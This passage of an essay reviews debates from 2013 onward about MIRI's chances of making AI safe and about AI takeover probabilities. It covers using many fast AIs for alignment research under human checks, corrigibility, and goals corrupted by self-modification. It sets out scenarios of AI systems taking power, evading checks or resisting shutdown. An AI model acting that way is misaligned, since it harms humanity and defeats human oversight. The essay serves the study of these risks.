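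Two of the outside critics in that conversation doubted that safety had to come first. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. He expected that building it in from the beginning would take the least technical work but much more effort to persuade others. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, suspected that many badly designed AIs would fail before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky accepted that a safe AI has to work, but thought an AI could work without being safe.

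Steinhardt also thought that people would have good reasons to get an AI's goals right well before it was superhuman. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, although he then described programs that infer a driver's goals by watching the driver. Yudkowsky said he believed that in 30 years still nobody would be working on it. He was wrong, since the leading AI companies now have their own alignment researchers.

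### Heroic epistemology

Yudkowsky told Furcas that sometimes the impossible can be done, that he did not know how to estimate the probability of that, and that they could work out the odds after succeeding. But he had refused to rely on odds of 1 in 10,000, and in a comment on *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, he disowned in advance any argument for MIRI that gave Friendly AI no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. It is hard to reject such odds as too low without at least a rough estimate.

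He called his alternative "heroic epistemology" (epistemology is the theory of what we can know and how). He was reacting against the outside view, in which people judge a case by a reference class of similar ones. For MIRI, that class might be small groups that set out to solve an enormous problem. In the inside view, people reason from the details of the case, such as which theorems the team needs and who is available to prove them. Wei Dai worried that inside views usually make people overconfident, and added that a typical donor has no inside view of Friendly AI.

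Yudkowsky thought that asking whether MIRI was an exception within its reference class was a distraction, so his position differed slightly from a plain preference for the inside view. He argued that someone deciding what to do should look for the best way to attack the hardest part of the problem, and for a plan that doesn't "rely on someone else performing a miracle". He also thought that staying with the hardest part was the way to find his unforeseen "avenue X". He called working on defences against engineered diseases, and hoping that somebody else would deal with AI, a "complete Hail Mary pass". He admitted that this reasoning was crude, and said he was not sure he trusted any other kind.

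He allowed one exception, for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training charity. MIRI had diverted money and effort to starting it, partly because its work brought more resources to Friendly AI. The exception is sensible, but it weakens the rule, because Shulman's other options, such as building up a movement of donors, were also meant to bring more resources to the problem later. Deciding which kinds of indirect help are close enough requires estimating how much each will help, which is the calculation the rule was supposed to avoid.

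Shulman had a less flattering explanation. He remembered Yudkowsky saying, when asked about probability, that he needed to believe in success to do productive work. Yudkowsky denied that he would ever say this, so they asked Anna Salamon, who had been present. She replied that he had never endorsed holding a false belief, but she recalled him saying something like it would be hard to do focused research while estimating a 1% chance of success. She also said he had sometimes discouraged others from giving estimates.

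Yudkowsky called the topic "wasted motion", and also a trap, because anyone who gives a high figure looks arrogant. He has a point about the trap, but outsiders can't tell whether someone who keeps quiet has a well-founded estimate.

### Founders, prime ministers and prize-winners

Yudkowsky's main objection to the outside view was that he knew of no even-handed rule for predicting that humanity will fail at Friendly AI that wouldn't also have predicted that Apple and Google would fail. The same rule would have ruled out three to five smaller "impossibilities" that he had already achieved.

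Shulman denied using such a rule. A forecaster with statistics on start-ups and the opinions of leading investors would have given Apple a medium chance of doing rather well, and a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 of enormous success. Google's founders committed themselves fully only after they had an algorithm that was plainly worth money. Yudkowsky had also picked both companies after they succeeded. Founders who fail are overconfident just as often, and successful founders often fail the second time, though their odds are somewhat better than a beginner's.

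Yudkowsky gave an example that he had not picked from the newspapers. He had expected Quixey, a start-up run by Tomer Kagan, to fail because its idea wasn't good enough. Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, had predicted that it would succeed because Kagan would succeed at anything he tried. By 2013 Quixey had got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, and he considered the matter settled in Vassar's favour. Shulman replied that he had heard Vassar say such things about a number of people, most of whom had not done as well. Quixey shut down in 2017, so Yudkowsky had considered the matter settled too soon.

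Shulman did think that people could spot unusual talent in advance. He knew Mark Zuckerberg before Facebook, and says he already expected him to make hundreds of millions of dollars if Zuckerberg went into business, though this example was also picked after the fact. In politics, he thought four facts made a British student's chances of high office remarkably predictable: attending Eton, earning a first-class degree in politics, philosophy and economics from Oxford, leading the Oxford Union, and starting work as a party adviser. On a logarithmic scale, a student with all four is most of the way from an average person's chance of becoming prime minister to certainty.

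Suppose a random Briton has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming prime minister, and a particular student has a 1 in 100 chance. Counting in factors of ten, the student is five-sevenths of the way from the random Briton to certainty, but will still almost certainly never be prime minister. Shulman said that nothing could convince him that a young person would *probably* get the job, because careers in politics depend too much on luck. In science, he could believe that an outstanding young researcher was a good prospect for work worthy of a Nobel Prize or Fields Medal, but not that anyone would do such work ten times, since nobody has. MIRI's plan seemed to him to need a long series of major discoveries by one small group in a limited time.

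He complained that Yudkowsky kept giving reasons why someone *could* do A, when a high estimate needed reasons why they *would* do A, then B and C. Yudkowsky's record also included failures. Shulman listed a programming language called Flare, an early design for general AI, and several attempts to recruit mathematicians, of which only the Harry Potter story had worked.

Repeated success is still evidence, and Shulman agreed that people should attribute it to ability rather than luck. Suppose one person in 100 has a gift that gives them a 50% chance of achieving a remarkable feat, while everyone else has a 1% chance. Someone who achieves the feat once has a 34% chance of having the gift. After a second success, this rises to 96%, and the chance of a third success is 48%, compared with 1.5% for the first.

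Wei Dai explained why this helps MIRI less than it seems to. Past successes raise a person's odds at tasks of roughly the same difficulty that use similar skills. They also raise the odds at much harder tasks, or tasks in other fields, but those odds stay low. In the example, suppose the gifted have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding at a far harder task, and everyone else has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Two earlier successes raise a person's chance at the harder task about fiftyfold, but only to 1 in 1,000. A hugely popular story is good evidence about the next story and some evidence about recruiting, but little evidence about inventing a new kind of AI. Wei Dai wrote that he would give up this way of reasoning only if Yudkowsky succeeded so spectacularly that he seemed to be "an alien avatar".

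Yudkowsky also thought that however many seemingly impossible things he did, the next person he met would discount them, on the grounds that they would not have heard of him otherwise.

### The search for a test

Yudkowsky then asked Shulman to name the first achievement that he thought was beyond Yudkowsky and that would make him abandon his framework if Yudkowsky managed it. Shulman disliked the question. He said a surprising achievement would change his opinion of Yudkowsky and of the problem, but not of whether statistics apply to reality. Still, he did name some results that would change his mind.

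Shulman said he would "stop complaining" if a small MIRI team produced two advances that researchers like Norvig considered as big as Judea Pearl's causal networks, although these would solve only some of the problems in building a safe AGI first. Pearl's networks are diagrams of what causes what. Computers can use them to calculate probabilities, and they transformed the way AI programs handle uncertainty.

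The other was a jury of AI experts, who would judge the output of MIRI's workshops against work by researchers with similar or better credentials, without knowing whose was whose, as far as possible. A reader's comment under Aaronson (2013), in *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago*, lists two drafts from that spring that the jury could already have read, one on cooperation between programs in the prisoner's dilemma and one on the probabilistic logic. Shulman expected the workshops to do about as well as the participants' records suggested, or somewhat better, because a workshop collects ideas that people have developed over a longer period. If the jury found MIRI many times more productive than its rivals, he would say his model was badly wrong.

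Yudkowsky accepted neither proposal. He thought MIRI should not publish advances as large as Pearl's, and that much less should be enough to attract funding. He also asked why Shulman needed two breakthroughs, since if Shulman thought MIRI could make even one giant breakthrough, he already had a lot of confidence in MIRI, and if he thought it nearly impossible, one should be enough to change his mind. This is sound probability theory, because someone who sees an event they gave a 1% chance should move sharply towards any rival view that gave it a higher chance. But the breakthrough would support the view that MIRI is very productive, which is a much weaker claim than that MIRI will avert a catastrophe.

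Yudkowsky thought that a jury of academics would recognise only overwhelming evidence, and that their standard would also reject cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom. Shulman, who had just discussed nanotechnology with its pioneer, Eric Drexler, disagreed. The experts did rather well in this case. A National Academy of Sciences panel had found no decisive argument that nanotechnology was impossible, and the people who doubted Drexler's timetable had turned out to be largely right.

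Jurors would also have been hard to find. Muehlhauser wanted people like Norvig, Russell and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to each spend hundreds of hours going through the arguments with MIRI first. Yudkowsky said that people who study the subject for long tend to become sympathetic, and that most others "make up crap on the spot". If that is how he saw experts, no jury could have satisfied both sides, because Shulman could object that jurors who had spent 400 hours with MIRI were no longer independent, and Yudkowsky could dismiss any others as ignorant.

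Shulman also suggested forecasting, because much of their disagreement was about the world rather than MIRI. He would take Yudkowsky's predictions more seriously if they did well in DAGGRE, a public forecasting project that covered politics and was adding technology. Yudkowsky wanted some people to promise large donations in writing first, and expected the next group of sceptics to explain away a good result. He said he had once answered nine out of ten questions correctly when asked to be 90% sure of each. A well-calibrated person would average nine, but ten questions are too few to be strong evidence, since someone who is right only 70% of the time would score nine or ten about 15% of the time.

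The search failed mainly because Yudkowsky and Shulman wanted to test different things. Yudkowsky was looking for an event that Shulman's method ruled out, but it ruled out very little. It gave lower probabilities to more impressive feats, and no feat would clearly have proved it wrong. Shulman wanted evidence about the whole estimate, which no achievement by the team could provide because so much of the estimate concerned other people. For a fair test, both had to put a probability on the same event beforehand. Shulman offered to choose one from a list of what MIRI planned to attempt over one, three and five years, but nobody in the thread gave him a list.

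Three years later, the Open Philanthropy Project organised something close to the jury. While considering a grant to MIRI, it asked twelve anonymous reviewers, four of its own technical advisers and eight outsiders, to assess three recent MIRI papers. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, called the result a very valuable record of expert opinion. But Shulman had asked for a comparison with other researchers, which this review did not provide.

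### Which parts are facts and which are rules

Yudkowsky makes factual claims about neglect, serial work, carelessness and design, and they could be false. The claim of neglect was accurate in 2013, but his forecast that the neglect would last was not. The claim about serial work is plausible but has little support beyond intuition. Nobody had measured how much care the mainstream took or how much the problem required, so "ten to a hundred times" was a guess. Competent people disagreed on the technical question of whether safety can be added late.

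"Attack the hardest part of the problem" is a rule, so it can be judged only as advice. It is probably good advice for a researcher planning the next twenty years of work, who will learn a lot along the way and can change direction. It is worse advice for a donor, who learns much less from each donation and could fund other work instead.

The rule against relying on someone else's miracle assumes that the rest of the world would need a miracle to cope. Shulman thought other people were fairly likely to cope, so the rule gives him no reason to change his mind.

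Direct work also has to do more good than harm. Wei Dai shared Shulman's worry that MIRI might speed up AI, and was thinking of its research on decision theory and logic. If a programme has a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe and a 2% chance of causing one that would not otherwise have happened, nobody should fund it, however directly it attacks the problem. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that the work would do net harm, since good deeds rarely backfire completely. Wei Dai replied that every AGI researcher says the same about their own work.

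Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, suggested a way to justify starting without an estimate. People can try something unproven mainly to find out whether it is possible, then continue if it works and stop if it doesn't. This fits much of what Yudkowsky said about learning from the problem itself, and it would justify a few cheap workshops even if success were very unlikely. But it requires some idea of what would count as failure, and Yudkowsky and Shulman never settled on one. MIRI eventually changed its strategy, but not because it had failed a test they had agreed on beforehand.

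## The case that a wider effort would solve it

Shulman thought the rest of the world could probably make AI safe without a miracle. He argued this in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, replying to Furcas, who expected catastrophe but thought MIRI might well prove decisive if humanity survived. Shulman strongly disagreed with that combination of views, and most of his reasons build on one another.

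### Why other people might succeed

The reasoning starts from Shulman's argument that if a small team could solve the problem, a large part of the AI field could solve it much faster once it started trying. He assumed a team of 10 to 50 people, who would have to make AI safe and also build AGI in less than 50 years.

Shulman expected the field to start working on the problem as AI came visibly closer. Bill Gates and Peter Norvig had already considered the danger and thought it was too early to act. Shulman took this as a judgement about timing, which they would revise if they saw AGI approaching or were building it themselves. That reading is generous, because people who think it is too early to act don't always notice when the time has come.

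He also expected early AI systems to help. People can restrain other people from crime, and the designers of an AI that is not vastly superhuman have further advantages, because they can alter, test and inspect it. They could use such systems for safety research, check the results, and use the improved methods to supervise slightly more capable systems. Advances in other fields might also help, such as better forecasting, stronger international institutions, or the arrival of brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) before AGI.

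MIRI's supporters could still argue, like Wei Dai, that the problem is mostly philosophical, so extra researchers would help less than Shulman expected.

### A fifty-year project in a month

Shulman's boldest claim was that if 10 to 50 people could do the work in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 "not very superhuman" AIs, running at 1,200 times human speed, could do it in less than a month.

Fifty people working for 50 years do 2,500 person-years of work. At 1,200 times human speed, 100 AIs would do 10,000 person-years in a month, so they would do the same 2,500 in about a week. Five hundred AIs would need a day and a half.

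Speed alone is enough to meet the deadline. An AI running 1,200 times faster than a person does 100 years of thinking in a month. It would finish a 50-year project in about 15 days, even if every step depended on the one before. On these numbers, Yudkowsky's argument that the work is serial is no reason to start early.

But that holds only if each AI can do by itself what a good researcher does over many years. Wei Dai could easily imagine AIs that were powerful in other ways but useless at the philosophical problems he thought Friendly AI required solving. Shulman replied that such AIs could predict what human philosophers would conclude, which would be nearly as good. Wei Dai answered that an AI that could do that would probably already be strongly superintelligent in other fields, and so highly dangerous.

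Shulman then explained that he meant much smaller tasks, such as searching for a machine-checkable proof of a lemma or predicting which of ten papers a researcher would find most useful. People would chain many such tasks together, run others in parallel, and have the systems check one another. This is a more believable picture of early AI, but it brings back the problem of serial work, because the project now has to be divided into small pieces. Nobody in the thread showed that a deep insight about an AI's goals could be assembled from thousands of lemmas.

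People also have to verify the results. Wei Dai objected that solving a 50-year problem in a month leaves very little time for human monitoring. If the AIs need 15 days, people have the other 15 for everything done at human speed, or about 1/1,200 of the original 50 years. If 1% of the steps have to wait for a person, those steps alone take six months. Shulman proposed random human checks to reduce the delay.

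Solving a 50-year problem in six months would still be a very good result, provided that the leading developer has six months to spare. Developers could use the same AIs to improve AI instead, and Wei Dai expected them to be better at that than at Friendliness. Shulman agreed that coordination was "the biggest challenge" for the approach. He argued that leaders in technological arms races had historically been more than a month ahead, and that the leader might also reach an agreement with its closest rival. A lead of a month or two is enough under his original calculation, but not if the work needs much human checking.

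Wei Dai doubted that the plan would be useful in many situations, because countries that trusted each other enough to hold back could choose something slower and safer, such as having an international team build Friendly AI while everyone else waited. That argument doesn't cover the case where one developer is a year ahead and nobody trusts anybody, though Wei Dai agreed that the plan might help there if safer options would take too long.

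Shulman offered the plan as one reason to doubt very high estimates of catastrophe, and never said that it was free of risk. The plan does not have to be likely to work to justify that doubt. If AI labour has a 30% chance of averting catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe without MIRI cannot be more than 70%.

### What this does to a "medium" estimate

Shulman called his point about AI labour "strategy-swallowing", meaning that one strategy provides most of the benefit of another. If early AIs can discover in a month what a small team would discover in decades, there is much less reason to have the small team.

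Every other workable route to safety weakens the case for a "medium" estimate in two ways. It makes catastrophe less likely even without MIRI, and it makes some of MIRI's successes redundant, because somebody else would have succeeded anyway.

Suppose MIRI has a 10% chance of solving the problem and nobody else has any. Catastrophe is certain without MIRI and 90% likely with it, so MIRI lowers the risk by ten percentage points, and every good future depends on it. Now suppose that the wider field has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem, and AI labour an independent 40% chance. Catastrophe is 30% likely without MIRI and 27% likely with it. MIRI still has a 10% chance of solving the problem, but it now lowers the risk by only three percentage points, and about 4% of good futures depend on it.

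The total risk also limits how much impact a programme can have. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman recalled that in the 2000s he might have put the chance of AI taking over by force at 10%. At that level, MIRI would have had to be certain to eliminate the risk to have the 10% impact he used as his test for "medium". Better evidence of Yudkowsky's talents could never have persuaded him that MIRI would do that.

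### Christiano's version of the argument

Paul Christiano later developed the most detailed version of this view. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

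In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) with nineteen points of agreement and a longer list of disagreements, mostly stated without argument.

In the agreements, Christiano gave up much of what Shulman had hoped for in 2013. He thought AI had a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity. He expected no consensus about the danger until it was already serious, and perhaps no "fire alarm" at all. Even with a consensus, he thought the world might respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he had put the chance that humanity would handle such a challenge well at 50%, and Covid-19 lowered his confidence. He also thought that many alignment projects avoided the key difficulties, so a larger field would not necessarily produce much more useful work.

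Shulman expressed similar doubts about mobilisation in a later forum comment. He was waiting to see whether media attention would lead more than a few hundred people to work on the problem itself. He wrote that Covid-19 did not seem to have ended the neglect of catastrophic pandemics, though one might have expected it to.

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about research. He accepted that people would have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really mattered, but he thought they could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. However, companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to learn from these. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but had a smaller effect on the scientific difficulty.

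Christiano also expected AI to become useful gradually, and thought that by the time systems could double the pace of AI research, they could greatly speed up alignment research too. This is a more careful version of Shulman's calculation, and it has a similar weakness. If AI speeds up dangerous work and safety work equally, safety researchers are no closer to finishing first unless somebody deliberately gives them more of the AI labour. Christiano acknowledged that AI would speed up both.

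Christiano wrote that in nearly every field it is much easier to check an answer than to produce one. That is true of a proof, but some of the difficulties he lists in a footnote to the same post make an AI's work hard to check. People make errors when they judge the work, and an AI trained on their judgements will learn to reproduce those errors. Some harmful actions have no recognisable consequences for many years. Christiano did not rely much on checking being easy, and said that it was not part of his central plans for alignment.

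Christiano was also unimpressed by the evidence that the problem was hard. Yudkowsky's confidence that it was hard came largely from his own experience of working on it, and Christiano thought that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. For example, he did not think MIRI's failure to find a formula for "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it, showed that corrigibility was unworkable. But if society has barely tried to solve the problem, nobody has much evidence that it is easy either, and Christiano agreed that it might be very hard.

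Finally, he rejected the idea that safety depends on a "pivotal act", a single decisive use of powerful AI, such as to restrict everyone else's access to powerful computers. He expected safe AI systems to reduce the danger in many smaller ways, by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking opportunities that a dangerous AI could have used to grow. If he is right, success doesn't depend on one team building powerful AI first, and most of the credit couldn't go to any one team.

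### Their estimates since then

In 2023 Christiano published a set of probabilities, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* lays out how they fit together:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die for other reasons connected with AI, such as more destructive wars | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
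| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

Alignment research mostly addresses the 22% chance of an AI takeover. Christiano attributed 15 percentage points of it to AI systems that people build, and the other seven to AI that those systems build later. He thought the 15% would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover. On those figures, the combined efforts of every researcher, company and government reduce the risk by about 35 percentage points. One institute would have to contribute more than a quarter of that reduction to lower the risk by 10 points.

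In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. He described them as a way of communicating his beliefs and did not claim to have derived them from a model. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly notes that people inside a lab can use such numbers as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

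Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) contrasted the statement with Christiano's long-standing belief that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His views have changed less than that suggests, since he had acknowledged most of the danger in 2022 and put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023. He has mainly changed his mind about how soon to expect it. He now thinks full automation of AI research could come within months or take several years. Six months after that, AI might have made more algorithmic progress than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the transformer, the design behind current language models.

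He also thinks such an explosion would make alignment harder, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Doing so would take coordination within and between countries, although developers could do a lot by themselves, including slowing down where necessary. So he still sees a way for a wider effort to succeed, but it now depends largely on institutions he had expected to struggle.

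A critic who commented on the statement thought that AGI companies had largely captured the AI safety field over the previous decade. That would be a problem for Shulman's original argument, because if most people who join the wider effort work for the racing companies, the field may have plenty of researchers and still be unable to make anyone wait.

Shulman has also become more worried about the race. In forum comments that seem to date from 2025 (*All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*), he put the chance of disastrous outcomes from AI at 10% or more, though he did not want a permanent ban. He thought most company leaders who expected to build AGI would like to take a year or two for safety testing as they approached it, if they had no competitors. But they do have competitors, and each company can decide that a little extra risk is worth taking for a lead, which raises the risk that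 the next company regards as normal.

For the same reason, Shulman opposed an early pause by the United States alone. He argued that it would let China catch up, and that a closer race would leave less time for alignment when it mattered most. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the case for binding international controls would be stronger nearer "crunch time". His 2013 calculation depended on the leader having at least a few weeks to spare, and he now treats that time as something governments may have to create.

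### Acting now or building capacity

If a wider effort is likely to solve the problem later, a donor may do more good by preparing for that effort than by paying for research now. To make this point, Shulman asked Yudkowsky to choose between ten researchers starting in 1960 and a billion-dollar effort starting in 1990. The later effort would also have "science courts" to clarify the state of the evidence, and teams working on brain emulation and cognitive enhancement as well as Friendly AI.

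Ten people working for 20 years put in 200 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, a billion dollars pays for 5,000 person-years, 25 times as many. The people doing that work would also have 30 more years of computer science to draw on. Shulman argued more generally that many important problems are not yet ready to be solved, and that people can build up their ability to solve them in the meantime. He noted that GiveWell, while working on global health, had gained influence much faster than the groups working on existential risk, and was starting to investigate global catastrophes.

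Yudkowsky wanted both, which was why MIRI had helped to start the Center for Applied Rationality, and he asked whether MIRI should be funding a third thing. He also said that a community of rational altruists in 1996 would have saved ten years, which is a strong argument for building such communities.

Waiting was the better choice in 1960 because AGI was still more than 30 years away. In 2013, Shulman said he would be surprised if anyone could reach it within 20 years. Ten years later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had once hoped for 40 or 50 years to build movements and prepare, but had not got them. This was partly why his estimate for a forcible takeover had risen from 10% to 20 or 25%.

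That weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't show that donors should have given the money to MIRI, because a shorter deadline makes recruiting people more urgent as well as research. Donors who chose to save in 2013 also faced the harder practical question of when to stop saving. Shulman expected people to see AI coming clearly enough to mobilise. Christiano shared much of his optimism about the research, but warned that there might never be a clear alarm.

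## The case that the research was aimed at the wrong target, and how it turned out

Shulman and Christiano thought that other people might well make AI safe without MIRI. Wei Dai agreed with Yudkowsky that the danger was grave and that humanity would probably coordinate badly, but he also expected a small team to fail. Other critics thought safety research was worth doing but that MIRI had chosen the wrong kind. MIRI has since abandoned most of its 2013 plan, so we can compare what everyone expected with what happened.

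### Philosophical problems that stay open

A small team might build a dangerous AI by accident while trying to build a safe one. Shulman thought a good team would guard against this by setting very high standards of proof and recognising its own limits. He wrote that one reason to keep the team small was that it could abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. Wei Dai (2013) quoted him in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* and asked how any team could meet such a standard.

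Wei Dai worried that a Friendly AI would have to act on some answer to philosophical questions, such as which computer programs count as people, or what humanity would want if it thought for longer. If the AI then shaped the whole future, its answers could become permanent. Philosophers have hardly ever settled an important question so thoroughly that nobody needed to reopen it. Yudkowsky himself had written that the outside view works best where problems resemble one another, people are wildly optimistic and unforeseen problems are common, and Wei Dai thought this described philosophy rather well.

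If a design rests on ten separate philosophical assumptions and the team is 90% sure of each, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. To be 90% sure of the whole design, the team has to be about 99% sure of each assumption. This calculation is too pessimistic if the AI could recover from some of the mistakes, or if one insight settles several questions at once. Still, very few philosophers have good grounds for being 99% sure of any controversial claim.

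One commenter objected that philosophy only looks stuck because the problems it solves become separate sciences. The philosopher David Chalmers had already considered this objection. In a 2009 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers on thirty major questions, opinion typically split somewhere between 50–50 and 70–30. Chalmers predicted that similar surveys from past centuries would show philosophers converging much less than other fields on the questions that used to matter most, but no such surveys exist, so this is a guess. Wei Dai's own answer is better. He argued that the problems that left philosophy were generally ones where people could check a proposed answer by proof or experiment, and he didn't think the philosophical problems in Friendly AI were like that.

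Yudkowsky expected the true answers to be short, perhaps a page each, once people had cleared up their confusion. He also didn't think he could learn much about himself from other philosophers' failures, because they approached problems in ways he would never consider. Wei Dai replied that a short answer can be very hard to find. For example, whether P equals NP is still an open problem in computer science, even though the answer is one word.

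He added that he feared Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong and think they were right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. Yudkowsky used to say that he had "solved metaethics", and Wei Dai had found the solution so unsatisfying that he wrote several posts explaining why. The people who invented utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory had also missed flaws that others found later. Donors therefore risk more than the few million dollars lost when a team knows it has failed, because a team that wrongly thinks it has succeeded could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

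Another commenter denied that safety required any of this philosophy. He suggested that developers could build AI that pursues whatever people would choose after longer thought, or that simply leaves people in charge so they can keep deciding. There are usually many ways to do something, he argued, and it would be odd if all of them required solving an open philosophical problem. Wei Dai answered that each design would raise its own hard problem, such as what it means for people to "remain in control" of a machine that influences their choices. The commenter replied that people often achieve things they can't formally define. That seems right, but it doesn't much help a team that has promised very high standards of proof.

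### Speeding up, slowing down

The same two people also argued about speeding up AI. Wei Dai's commenter would tentatively welcome anything that brought serious safety work forward twice as much as AI. For example, if AI arrives a year earlier but safety research starts two years earlier, researchers gain a year. He had accepted a ratio of 1.1 to 1 until Shulman persuaded him to require a higher one.

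Wei Dai doubted that an early start would help so much, because safety techniques depend on how the AI works. Careful developers would have to stop and adapt their methods to each new design, while careless ones went ahead and took over the economy. He thought only a "singleton", a single power such as a world government that can stop everyone else, could prevent the careless from winning, and he did not expect humanity to organise one in time.

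Wei Dai had suggested his preferred alternative as early as 2004, when he opposed the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI. He proposed delaying AI while making people smarter, for instance by selecting embryos or cloning geniuses. If the problem is too hard for the philosophers we have, it makes sense to want better ones. But a cloned genius would take a couple of decades to grow up, so the plan depends on someone delaying AI for that long, and Wei Dai was pessimistic about coordination.

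### The meeting of October 2013

Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei had more practical doubts. Karnofsky opened the October 2013 conversation by admitting that the three of them often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was. Steinhardt was then a graduate student in computer science, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) later published a list of the main disagreements, drafted by Steinhardt, with replies by Yudkowsky.

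They began by discussing whether safety had to come first. Amodei imagined Google using statistical learning to build a vision system within 10 or 20 years, with no thought for safety, and asked whether Yudkowsky would put it inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would, provided it only formed beliefs and did not influence how the AI rewrote itself. His objection to adding safety late therefore applied to a finished AI as a whole, not to every part of it.

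The argument about proof and testing was harder to resolve. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust, and that approaches based on logic were unlikely to reach human-level AI. Amodei said everyone agreed that a general AI would be far more complicated than a Mars rover, and the question was whether engineers should respond by trying harder to get formal proofs or by giving up on them and thinking statistically.

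Yudkowsky wanted a proof about the AI's own reasoning, above all about the step where it changes its code. He did not want proofs about the outside world, for which he called logic a terrible fit. He wanted a proof because small risks accumulate. If each change has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 changes and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. Testing can show that one change is probably fine, but an AI that improves itself thousands of times needs each change to be much closer to certain. He doubted that testing could give anyone even 90% confidence in a superintelligence.

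The calculation is correct, but it assumes an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself without anybody checking the results. Steinhardt had doubts about this assumption too, saying that self-modification could quite possibly be the wrong way to think about AI, though he didn't feel strongly either way.

Karnofsky thought MIRI was working on the right problems too early. He had suggested that advanced AI might resemble Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person. People could use such a tool to help solve the philosophical problems, and without it he put MIRI's odds at "basically zero". Yudkowsky answered with a story in which somebody asks the tool for a way to cure malaria, and its plan includes a small, powerful AI labelled "malaria cure efficiency enhancer". The plan works, but nobody has understood what they are building. Amodei said people could ask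 the tool to predict the world with and without that component and notice the difference. Yudkowsky replied that somebody would have stopped the tool from predicting more than a year ahead, as a safety measure.

Much of this depended on whether people would be able to see what an AI was thinking. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because they could. Amodei called this issue the "linchpin" of the whole debate.

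### Whether the first problem mattered

MIRI's best-known problem was the Löbian obstacle, which stops an AI from approving a successor that uses the same proof system. Yudkowsky told the meeting, in the transcript that MIRI published, that he valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and because he thought it could be a way into the larger subject of how an AI reasons about itself. He did not consider the obstacle a major barrier to safe AI, although outsiders naturally assumed that MIRI did, and he thought it "probable" that it would turn out not to matter.

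Starting with a toy problem is a respectable approach that many sciences have used, but it adds a step to any estimate of success, because progress on the toy problem has to lead to progress on the real one. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could learn what somebody values when nobody can write those values down. Yudkowsky suggested another problem, how to build an AI that lets people switch it off even though that would stop it from achieving its goal. Steinhardt thought other problems had to come before the hard version of that one.

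They also disagreed about who should do the work. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before academics could take over. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because academics are trained to turn vague problems into exact ones. According to notes published by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser in January 2014 that MIRI's trouble with other researchers was largely cultural. He would have started the argument with the harm that badly engineered software already does and society's growing reliance on software. Muehlhauser had drafted an essay along those lines, but some people had found the approach dull.

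### Publishing results or building the machine

Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that the problem was too big for him and his team. He said it needed a field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant academics, and that MIRI should be trying to create one. Yudkowsky said he would find this much more attractive if he could picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier.

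This rested on Yudkowsky's rough estimate that 10% of the work was giving the AI the right goals and 90% was building the rest of the AI carefully enough for those goals to survive. If so, most useful results about Friendly AI would also be results about AGI. A careless developer could use them, and Muehlhauser said that somebody would.

But secrecy makes Wei Dai's problem worse. He had asked Yudkowsky how the rest of a team would catch his mistakes if he was its only philosopher. In 2025 Wei Dai said he would accept a design as properly scrutinised if thousands of world-class researchers had examined it for years or decades, as cryptographers do before governments adopt a new code. MIRI could not have arranged this while working quickly and in private. Nobody at the meeting had a solution, and I doubt one exists for a team that plans to build the AI itself.

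MIRI's position was less settled than Yudkowsky's. When he and Muehlhauser rewrote its mission statement in early 2013, they compromised on wording that allowed MIRI to build an AI "as necessary", after research, public education and advice. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to build one.

### Good mathematics and a 10% credence

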